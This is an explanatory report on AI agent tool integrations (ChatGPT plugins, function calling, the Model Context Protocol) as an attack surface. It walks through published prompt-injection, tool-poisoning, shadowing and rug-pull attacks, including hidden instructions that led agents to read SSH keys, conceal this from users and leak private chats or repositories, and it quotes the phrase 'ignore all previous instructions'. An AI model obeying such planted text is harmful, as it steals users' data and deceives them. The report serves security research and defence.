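# Plugins, tool integrations and the Model Context Protocol as an attack surface for AI agents

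## How did language models come to use outside tools, and what did each step expose?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that can read from other computer systems and act on them, for example by searching the web, opening files, sending email or running code. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The surrounding program provides functions, called tools, and runs them when the model's output calls for them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced plugins in March 2023 as a way for outside developers to attach tools, and added a more general mechanism, function calling, that June. In November 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools that has since become the predominant one.

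A system's attack surface consists of all the points where an attacker can feed it input or extract data from it. A chatbot that only exchanges text with its user has a small attack surface. Unless outsiders tamper with the model's training or break into the company's servers, they have to persuade the user to paste something into the chat. Even then, the chatbot only produces text, which has no effect until a person acts on it.

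A chatbot that can read web pages gives outsiders a way to manipulate it, even if it cannot take actions. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat could see the sites open in a user's browser if the user gave permission. Researchers planted instructions in a web page that made the chatbot try to trick visitors into revealing personal details. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, shared the demonstration and warned that letting chatbots consume arbitrary text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble" (Willison, 2023).

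In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. An early definition by Thacker (2023) emphasized where the instructions are placed. The attacker never talks to the model but leaves them somewhere a search tool will pick them up, usually on a web page. The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the page as one run of text, with nothing that reliably distinguishes the user's instructions from the attacker's.

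### ChatGPT plugins

To offer a ChatGPT plugin, a developer wrote two documents. The manifest gave the plugin's name, its login method and two descriptions of what it did, one for people and one for the model. The interface description listed the requests that the developer's server would accept and the data each one needed. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduced both documents for the travel site Kayak, whose flight search would approximate the origin if the user left it out. Once a user switched a plugin on, OpenAI added the plugin's documentation to the conversation for the model to read. When the user asked for a flight, the model matched the request against the descriptions and produced a call to Kayak's server. The server returned results, which the model turned into prose.

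The model therefore received two pieces of text written by a third party, the description before the user had asked for anything and the server's answer afterwards. Whatever the model put into the call was also sent to the developer's server. OpenAI knew of the danger from the start. Its testers found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received. The company limited its own browsing plugin to requests that fetch pages, which it expected to reduce some risks but not remove them.

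Within two months Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had working attacks. The early ones were pranks. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* describes how he added a line to a video's transcript that made ChatGPT, which was summarising the video through a plugin, tell a joke and call itself a genie. A second test mattered more because it showed that content from one plugin could trigger another. Text on a web page made ChatGPT start a flight search through the Expedia plugin without further input from the user.

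Rehberger then combined the two halves in an attack described in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on the researcher's blog, Embrace the Red. The victim asks ChatGPT to open a page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin. Instructions on the page direct ChatGPT to fetch the victim's latest email through Zapier, a plugin with access to the user's mail, and to summarise it in twenty words. ChatGPT then adds the summary to a web address controlled by the attacker and loads it, which sends the attacker the summary. This last step requires only an ordinary request to fetch a page, which OpenAI had also allowed in its own browser. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, knew of no earlier working attack that extracted private data through plugins.

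In this case, Rehberger called ChatGPT a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone else. The user had given Zapier permission to read the mail. Zapier's developers responded by requiring the user to confirm such actions while logged in. Embrace the Red explained that the login mattered because injected text could also have made ChatGPT click a confirmation link that required no login.

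That repaired one plugin. Rehberger then counted 51 plugins, out of 445 in the store, that used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another without being given the password. A sample of them included more with the same weakness. The worst example in Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* is Chat with Code, a plugin for GitHub, where programmers store their software. A web page could make the plugin turn all of a user's private code public. OpenAI's published rules already barred plugins that acted without asking the user. The company removed Chat with Code only after a discussion reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, according to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*.

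These were demonstrations by one person against chosen targets. Iqbal and colleagues took a wider view. They collected the manifests and interface descriptions of 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, read them by hand, then installed and tried the ones that looked capable of harm, revising a list of possible attacks as they went. They organised the list by who could harm whom:

- **Plugin and user.** ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for managing remote computers, asked users for their passwords or private keys, enough for its developer to take over the machines.
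- **Plugin and platform.** The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon listings, contained an instruction to reply always in English. With AMZPRO switched on but not in use, ChatGPT answered a request in Urdu in English.
- **Plugin and plugin.** Expedia's description told ChatGPT to use it "ALWAYS" for travel questions, and ChatGPT did so without asking, although two rival travel plugins were also installed.

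Iqbal and colleagues recorded what plugins were able to do, and acknowledged that careless design or bugs might explain all of it. AMZPRO is still the most instructive case, because one innocent sentence in its description changed ChatGPT's behaviour in a conversation that had nothing to do with the plugin. The later attack called tool poisoning puts a hostile sentence in the same place. OpenAI thanked the researchers but replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, and the researchers told the company they disagreed.

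Some of the flaws were familiar web software mistakes that had nothing to do with language models, but they were more serious when a plugin had access to a user's GitHub account. Carmel (2024), in *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites*, reported three login flaws found by researchers at the firm Salt Security. The first involved the approval code that ChatGPT issued when a user installed a plugin. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT plugin flaws could have allowed hackers to take over other accounts*, an attacker could send a victim the code for a malicious plugin instead, and that plugin might then receive whatever the victim typed. The second was in PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins, which did not properly verify who was making a request. Salt Security found that an attacker could supply someone else's user number, take over that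 person's account with a plugin and, through it, reach their GitHub code. The third let an attacker take over a user's plugin account by getting the user to click a crafted link. SecurityWeek reported that Salt demonstrated this flaw on a charting plugin and disclosed all three to OpenAI and the developers concerned.

By then OpenAI was phasing out plugins. It stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and let existing ones run until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on the company's forum. It kept a similar design for the "actions" in custom GPTs. OpenAI has since started using the name "plugin" again, and its *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes list one that reads a Mac user's text messages and can send new ones.

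### Function calling

Plugins worked only inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced function calling, which let any developer build the same loop into any program. The developer describes functions to the model, which OpenAI had trained to recognise when a request needs one and to reply with the function's name and arguments in a format that software can parse. If a user asks to invite Anya for coffee, the model replies with a call to `send_email`, with the recipient and the message filled in.

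The developer's application sends that email, not the model. OpenAI's current developer guide describes five steps. The application sends the model the user's prompt and a list of functions, receives a function call, runs its own code with the call's arguments, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or another call. Any effect on the outside world happens in the third step, in the developer's code, so the developer can check a call, show it to the user or refuse it before anything runs.

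Function calling thus moved safety decisions from OpenAI to individual developers. OpenAI had kept a store for plugins and at least written rules for it, but now each developer chose which functions to expose and whether to ask for confirmation before running them. The entry points for attacks stayed much the same. A function's output goes back to the model and can carry injected instructions, and its description goes into the system message, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation. Putting descriptions there is harmless while developers write their own, but if they copy one from a third party, the third party's words sit among the application's own instructions.

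OpenAI published a warning alongside the feature, citing a proof of concept in which untrusted data from a tool's output directed the model to take unintended actions. Rehberger publicly asked whether this was the email attack. OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have users confirm any step with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

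### The Model Context Protocol

With function calling, each application still needed its own code for each service, so 10 applications and 100 services could require 1,000 integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each service implements the standard once, so the same set needs only 110 implementations.

MCP has three parts, which *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) defines based on the official documentation. The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat app or a code editor. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data through the protocol. An MCP client runs inside the host and holds the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers normally runs five clients.

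A session begins with a listing. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a schema for its arguments and a tool description, the text that tells the model what the tool does and how to use it. The host loads these descriptions into the model's context. When the model's output calls for a tool, the host passes the call to the right client, which sends the server a short message. For an imaginary flight-search tool it would look like this:

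```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_flights",
            "arguments": {"from": "Oslo", "to": "Rome"}}}
```

The server runs the tool and returns a result, the host adds the result to the context, and the model carries on, perhaps with another call. (Under the July 2026 revision, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced, each request also carries the protocol version and the client's identity.)

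MCP tools have the same two entry points as plugins, the description and the result, and local servers add another. A ChatGPT plugin ran on its developer's machine, but an MCP server can run on the user's. In this arrangement, which uses what the protocol calls the stdio transport, the host runs a command, often one stored in a settings file, and exchanges messages with the resulting process. Unless the host confines it, that process can do what the user's own programs can do.

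MCP's larger change is that any server can connect to any compatible host. ChatGPT users could already combine plugins, and Rehberger's email attack depended on it, but only within one product, where one company decided which plugins to admit. With MCP, a user may connect a search tool by a hobbyist, an employer's database and a mail service in one session, even if the three developers have never heard of one another. The descriptions and results from all three end up in the same context, so text that arrives through the search tool can prompt a call to the mail service.

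The protocol does not enforce an approval step, so whether a person sees that call before it runs depends on the host. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP servers, using a language model for most of the classification. They found that 90.8% logged at least some of what happened and 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% held a tool call until the user approved it. The study shows that many developers left out the approval step when they were free to, but it cannot show how most people's agents behave, because it counts applications rather than users and covers only public GitHub code.

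### The spread of MCP

Anthropic's competitors also adopted MCP. OpenAI did so in 2025, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, a blog post by the software vendor Drag, and Google provides MCP integrations. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

Monthly downloads of the MCP software kits, the code libraries for building clients and servers, had passed 400 million by July 2026, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Model Context Protocol project put the figure at close to half a billion on the same day. Both figures count downloads rather than people, and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, far fewer than developers had published elsewhere.

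*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the fullest picture of those servers. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 19,388 working entries with a total of 177,436 tools, up from about 4,900 tools in January 2025. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, analyse it, or act on outside systems, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human checkers agreed with its labels 81% of the time. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of usage from tools that act on outside systems rose from 27% to 65%.

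"Usage" here means package downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server, whether or not the tool is called, and servers that run remotely are not counted. Only 36% of published tools could act, so the rise reflects what developers chose to install, and Stein cautions that much of this may be trial rather than routine work. Even so, the method alone does not easily explain the rise, because the share among servers from registered companies went from 21% to 71%.

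Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. An agent with a browser can read pages that anyone may have written and also fill in forms and press buttons, so a single connection provides both halves of Rehberger's attack. The number of servers able to make payments also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

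## How can a tool server or planted text take over an agent?

An attacker can attack an agent through a tool's description, by running the server that supplies it, or through a tool's result, by planting text where a legitimate server will fetch it. Security researchers demonstrated both methods in the spring of 2025, using accounts and servers they had set up for the purpose.

### A poisoned tool description

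On 1 April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for AI agents, described an attack they named tool poisoning. Their *MCP Security Notification* (2025) defines it as putting malicious instructions in a tool description, where the model reads them but the user normally does not.

Their example was a tool that adds two numbers, which they connected to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool also took a text argument called `sidenote`. Its description began with a statement that the tool does addition, followed by a block of instructions for the model, marked as important. The model was to read two files on the user's computer and copy their contents into `sidenote`, supposedly because the tool would not work otherwise. One file was Cursor's list of MCP servers, which typically holds the credentials for them. The other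 was a private SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other computers. The instructions also told the model not to mention the files and to talk about the mathematics of addition instead.

When the user asked for a sum, the model had this whole description in its context. It read both files and produced a call containing the two numbers and the files' contents. Cursor then asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed little more than the tool's name. Even the expanded view left out the SSH key. The user approved what looked like a simple addition, and Cursor passed the credentials to the attacker's server.

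The published code did nothing further with the data. If the server runs remotely, the data has already left the user's machine. A local server still has to send it on, and Willison's *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025) includes a version of the tool that does so. But an unconfined local server could read the files itself. Tool poisoning therefore adds most to what a remote or confined server can do, because the agent reads files that the server cannot reach.

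Invariant Labs proposed that hosts show users the full description and mark which parts are meant for the model. That would have exposed the adding tool, whose hidden text was blunt. It helps less against an attacker who expects users to read the description. *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that control characters can hide text from someone reading in a terminal while the model still receives it. Hosts have also been slow to show users more. Nearly a year after the disclosure, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) still listed hidden arguments and unscanned descriptions among the weaknesses of MCP clients.

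Software can catch some malicious tool descriptions. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for commands naming tools or web addresses, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the paper's 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The attacks it missed included some phrased as company policy, some in other languages and some that placed the instructions outside the description. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that had a good reason to point the model to another tool. Honest descriptions are also meant to instruct the model, so a scanner cannot cleanly separate them from hostile ones. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code of 11 popular agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, and found that none checked descriptions.

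### Descriptions that act without a call

In their second experiment, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor to two servers. The trusted server offered a tool for sending email, and the attacker's server offered the adding tool with a new description. In that description, the attacker had hidden a claim that, for technical reasons, every email had to go to a particular address, with the real recipient named in the body, and that the user did not need to be told. When the user asked the agent to email someone, the agent sent the message to the attacker.

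The adding tool never ran. The email server received a well-formed request and sent the email, and only the request's arguments showed that the recipient had changed. Invariant Labs called this "tool shadowing", where a description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tool. It works because the same model reads every tool's description and fills in every tool's arguments.

In a simpler variant that needs no persuasion, the attacker's server offers a tool with the same name as a trusted one, and the host may call the wrong one. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns of such collisions. A simple check can prevent this attack. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, does not register a second tool under a name already in use, which blocked the 14 scenarios that relied on a copied name. No equally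 simple check exists for a description that mentions another server's tool.

Invariant Labs recommended data-flow controls between servers as a defense against shadowing, and named its own product as an example. These controls are rules, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, that limit what can pass from one server's tools to another's. They can stop an agent from reading a file through one server and sending it out through another. In the email attack, however, the attacker's server supplied only the description, and the message went out through the tool the user had meant to use. To catch that, a rule would have to compare the recipient with the one the user asked for, which is harder than keeping two servers apart.

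Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* calls attacks of this kind "line jumping" because a tool description can influence the model as soon as the host connects to the server, before there is any tool call for the user to approve. The firm's test description claimed that the user's computer ran an unusual variant of Linux on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix actually let anyone on the machine read and change the files in the user's home folder. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tried, including Claude Desktop, added it to commands they ran through other tools.

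Approving each call has some value because the user can still refuse such a command. But by then the model has already followed the attacker's instructions, and the user sees only the resulting command. Trail of Bits notes that people often use an assistant for work they don't know well, so they may be poor judges of an unfamiliar command. Many code editors also let the agent run commands without asking. In 2026, Willison noted in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic had since made "auto mode", which spares users from approving each action, the default for its coding agent Claude Code on several plans.

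Trail of Bits suggested, but did not demonstrate, that a tool description could do harm without any tool call, by leading a model to write subtly insecure code or omit security warnings from its answers. Approval prompts for tool calls cannot catch either, so the firm wants a check between the server and the model's context. It also advises users to disable servers they do not need. This is cruder than scanning descriptions but more dependable, because a description that the host never loads cannot affect the model.

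### Changing a description after approval

Even a user who reads every tool description is vulnerable to a rug pull, in which the server changes a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) demonstrated this with an agent connected to two servers. A legitimate server gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp account, and the attacker's server offered a random fact of the day. The fact tool had a harmless description when the user installed it. On its second launch, the attacker's server supplied a different description, which the host loaded without telling the user.

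The new text shadowed WhatsApp's sending tool. It instructed the model to replace the recipient of any message with the attacker's number and, if the agent had already listed the user's chats in that session, to append them. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker along with the chats.

Cursor did show an approval dialog, with an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting. The injected text had specified a long run of spaces after the greeting, which pushed the stolen chats past the right edge of the box, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. The data travelled over WhatsApp itself, and the agent never called the fact tool. Confining the attacker's server would not have helped, because it only supplied a description. Invariant Labs adds that a server could make the switch only briefly, or only for chosen users, leaving little trace.

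The remedy is to pin each tool's description when the user approves the tool. The host stores a hash of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Whenever the server lists its tools again, the host recomputes the hashes and blocks any tool whose hash no longer matches. In July 2025, Trail of Bits released a program that works similarly but saves the approved text itself. It sits between the host and a server and withholds every description until the user has reviewed it. If a tool's description or arguments change, the program blocks that tool until the user approves it again. If the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

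OpenAI pins descriptions centrally for published ChatGPT plugins. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez asked why ChatGPT still used an old description after an edit, and was told that ChatGPT keeps a reviewed snapshot and any change needs a new review. *Updating a published app*, documentation from the MCP hosting company Alpic, describes the same arrangement for Claude.ai.

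Pinning is less common elsewhere. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined compares a tool's description with an earlier version. When the two researchers reported a rug pull to the maintainers of MCP's software kit, the maintainers rejected the report and replied that hosts provide the protection by reviewing tool calls. The WhatsApp dialog suggests that such review is weak protection. Outsiders cannot easily check for changes either. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, does not keep versions of tool definitions, so it cannot show that a tool has changed.

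Pinning stops silent changes but doesn't protect against a description that was already malicious when the user approved it. Users must also review each later change, and Trail of Bits warns that frequent legitimate updates will tire them until they approve changes without reading them. It suggests that organisations have security staff review the changes instead.

A pin also covers only the tool's description, not the program behind it. A reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* confirms that ChatGPT freezes the tool list but still sends calls to the developer's live server. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much can change behind a fixed version number by sending the same requests to 59 tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to answer differently. The causes they identified were innocent,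 such as fresh weather data or a change in a software library, but the version pin would not have revealed a hostile change either.

Chen and colleagues propose pinning a tool's behaviour with ProbeID, which records the tool's answers to a set of test requests when the user approves it. ProbeID later repeats some or all of the requests and refuses the tool if the answers differ. In a trial with tampered tools, this reduced the number of tasks that received wrong data from 15 of 16 to 9. The remaining failures came from two tools whose test requests did not trigger the altered behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap, which is that a tool can pass every test by answering correctly while it copies the user's data elsewhere.

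### An honest server with planted text

Every attack described so far requires the victim to install the attacker's server. On 9 April Invariant Labs added a version of the WhatsApp attack that works without this step. The attacker needs only the victim's phone number, and sends the victim a message containing the instructions. When the agent lists the user's chats, the legitimate WhatsApp server returns the attacker's message with the others.

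The wording that had worked in a tool description failed at first in a message. The agent leaked the user's contacts only after the researchers began the message with characters that imitated the end of a chat record, so that the instructions appeared to be outside it. Invariant Labs suspects that models give tool results less weight than tool descriptions, partly because of their training. If so, running a server gives an attacker more influence than planting text, but planted text can reach people who would never install a suspicious server.

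In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025), Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner showed how much an attacker can extract with such text. The user in their demonstration had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's official MCP server. The user's account held a public repository (a project's collection of files) with a Pac-Man game, and several private repositories. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. The attacker filed one that praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and asked for additions about the author based on all the author's repositories.

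The user then asked Claude to look at the open issues. Claude 4 Opus, a new model at the time, read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository. Because the repository was public, anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

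GitHub's server worked as designed. It returned the issues the user wanted to see and carried out requests that the account's permissions allowed. The tool descriptions were accurate and had not changed, so displaying or pinning them would not have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison called this combination "the lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a comment on the GitHub case, and set out the idea in full three weeks later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). GitHub's server supplied all three through private repositories, public issues and pull requests, respectively. In Rehberger's email attack on ChatGPT, they were split across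 two plugins.

For this reason, the risk depends on all the tools the host has loaded and everything the model has read so far, and nobody can judge it by inspecting one tool. A tool that reads private files cannot leak them in a session where no hostile text comes in and nothing goes out. If the user adds a web browser to that session, the file-reading tool becomes part of an attack route, even though its code has not changed. Willison objects to MCP because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Vendors have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data leaves, but they cannot do this for combinations that users put together.

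The trifecta describes theft, but an agent can do other damage without all three parts. Trail of Bits' false Linux prefix exposed the user's files on the machine without sending anything out. If an agent can delete files, planted text alone can make it do so.

Invariant Labs proposed a data-flow rule for the GitHub case that limits an agent to one repository per session. Under this rule, Claude could still have read the malicious issue, but not the private repositories. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so no wording in the issue can get around it. However, the rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories. The published version covers only a list of GitHub actions, so an agent could still send private code out through an email tool in the same session.

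Other remedies limit what the agent can reach or send. The NSA criticises the blanket access that users grant to GitHub's server, and recommends keeping tools for public data separate from tools for sensitive data. It also advises organisations to filter outgoing connections. A filter that only checks the destination would have missed both the WhatsApp and the GitHub attacks, because the data left through services the user had approved. GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access credentials, to stop them from leaking. This helps protect valuable credentials, but the scan would miss private details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

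Willison is suspicious of products that promise to detect injected instructions. Their makers often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying. Willison advises people who combine their own tools to avoid the trifecta entirely. That rules out some ordinary set-ups, such as an agent with full use of an email account, which can read private messages, receive text from anyone who knows the address, and send mail to anyone.

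## How often do these attacks work, and have they caused real harm?

In tests on models from 2025 and earlier, agents carried out about a third of the attacks that researchers hid in tool descriptions. Newer models appear to resist planted instructions far better, although their makers do not publish separate figures for poisoned tool descriptions. In the best-documented theft by a malicious MCP server, the server's own code copied the data, so the theft did not depend on fooling a model.

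### Measuring tool poisoning

Invariant Labs showed that tool poisoning could work, but not how often. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the success rate with 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. In each case, the researchers added one poisoned tool to a legitimate server's list, gave the agent a harmless request and recorded which tool calls it produced. They tested 20 model settings, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two.

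The poisoned descriptions followed three patterns:

- The attacker's tool offers something useful, such as the time, and its description tells the model to read the user's SSH key first.
- The tool poses as a security check and requires the model to read the key before any file operation. A request to create a file then sets off the attack.
- The description changes the details of a legitimate call, as in Invariant Labs' shadowing experiment with email.

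Changing the details of a call worked best, with an average success rate of 46.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to detect such a change because it still calls the tool the user wanted.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent called a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious act. The attack success rate, the share of valid runs in which this happened, averaged 36.5% across the 20 settings. It ranged from 5.1% for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

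These rates assume that the user has already connected the malicious server and that the host neither screens descriptions nor asks for approval, so they do not measure an ordinary user's risk of losing data. However, Wang and colleagues generated their descriptions from templates and did not tune them against each model, so a determined attacker might do better.

Models almost never refused the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still rejected fewer than 3% of them. The success rate against it was 34.3%. Across the benchmark, most failed attacks failed because the agent did what the user had asked and ignored the hidden text. In another 18.9% of failures, the agent called the attacker's tool directly. These calls count as failures because they are less stealthy, but they can still send data to the attacker's server.

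Ignoring an attack protects the user less than refusing it, because the user gets no warning that a connected server is hostile and the attacker can reword the description and try again.

### Are abler models easier to fool?

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their clearest evidence comes from Qwen3, which they tested at four sizes with reasoning on and off. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training.

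| Qwen3 model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning more than doubled the attacks' success rate at every model size. Size had no consistent effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the 8-billion one and the largest was safer than the 32-billion one. Comparisons between companies' models show no clear pattern either. The attacks succeeded 70.2% of the time against Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, about twice the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attacks on some weak models may have failed only because the models could not carry out the attacker's steps, and that protection would disappear as the models improved.

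Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results suggest that a model can learn to resist a familiar attack while remaining vulnerable to others. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with the "important" marker that Invariant Labs had used in its published example. Across all models, the marker made attacks slightly more effective. Against Claude, however, the success rate of attacks that changed a call's details fell from 47.7% to 6.4%. When the researchers instead told the model to ignore all previous instructions, the rate was 53.7%.

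An attack's success also depends on where its text is placed. Wang and colleagues took attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On the smallest Qwen3 model, at most 0.1% succeeded. A tool result is the most recent text the model has read, whereas a description sits among many others and has to specify when the model should act, which the InjecAgent texts did not do. How well a model resists one kind of injection is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists the other.

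### Newer models

All the models in MCPTox are now old, and the main evidence on newer ones comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Claude Fable 5 is the same model with stricter safeguards. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card shows that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Adaptive attackers change their text in response to failures, so this test is harder than MCPTox, which uses fixed descriptions. However, Anthropic judged the new model broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 across its tests of malicious attacks on agents.

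In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rate for tools and outside content matters more for a user with several MCP servers.

None of these figures measures poisoned tool descriptions separately, so they cannot show how far MCPTox's 36.5% has fallen. The models tested are also not the latest, since Anthropic has now released Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

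Small success rates still matter because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.41%, an attacker would need about 170 attempts for a 50% chance.

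Real attempts are not independent. A text that a model has ignored once will often fail again, which lowers the attacker's odds of success, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise them. An attacker can also reach many agents by posting one text on a popular web page.

### Comparing host applications

The host can add protection that the model lacks. A team at the New York Institute of Technology tested seven hosts in November 2025 and published the results in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. They connected each host to a malicious server and tried four poisoned tools. One closely followed Invariant Labs' adding tool, which requests secret files. The others were designed to log the user's activity, hide a phishing address behind a "Click here" link, and get the agent to download and run a script.

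| Host | Secret files | Activity log | Phishing link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

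"Unsafe" means the attack went through undetected, and "partial" means it ran with warnings or limits. Cursor failed all four tests. In the file test, it leaked the files much as it had in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

The researchers concluded that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, but their experiment cannot fully separate the two. Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still differed on three of the four attacks, so the host makes some difference. However, Cursor used its default mix of models, and Gemini CLI and Langflow ran other models, so some of Cursor's failures may have come from the model.

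Not every "safe" result reflects a defence built into the host. Claude Desktop passed the file test because the model refused to read the files. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the link test because, according to the researchers, they run in a terminal and cannot produce clickable links. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script only "when explicitly instructed", so those two failures are weaker evidence that a hidden description can take control of the agent. The study gives one verdict for each combination rather than a success rate, and it tested versions that are now about a year old.

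### How common are dangerous servers?

Both experiments began with a malicious server already connected. To estimate how common such servers are, Hasan, Li and colleagues collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 for *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025). They reported general security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%, though neither percentage is calculated from all 1,899 servers.

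Hasan and colleagues excluded projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, a measure of popularity, which left 583 projects. A standard code scanner found flaws in 42 (7.2%). Half of the 42 had exposed credentials, such as a developer's key for OpenAI's services left in published code. An exposed key mainly endangers its owner, because a thief can run up charges on the account. It does not give an attacker control of a user's agent. The scanner found no flaws in the servers that companies maintained for their own products.

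The 5.5% figure comes from a much smaller sample. Testing for tool poisoning meant installing each server and supplying its credentials, so the researchers drew a random sample of 83 servers and managed to scan 73. The scanner, made by Invariant Labs, flagged about four, so the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%. The flags mark potential poisoning and do not establish that anyone meant harm. The scanner also missed other dangers that the researchers found by hand, including a notes server that needed access to the whole disk and a game-development server set to approve some sensitive actions automatically.

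Later surveys looked at servers running on the public internet. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) detected more than 21,000 and found that 91.8% of those he tested did not use OAuth for login. Some of these servers may check users in other ways, and those that offer only public data may not need a login. More worryingly, he found 687 tools that let callers run commands on the server's computer without access controls. An attacker who finds one can call it directly, without deceiving a model.

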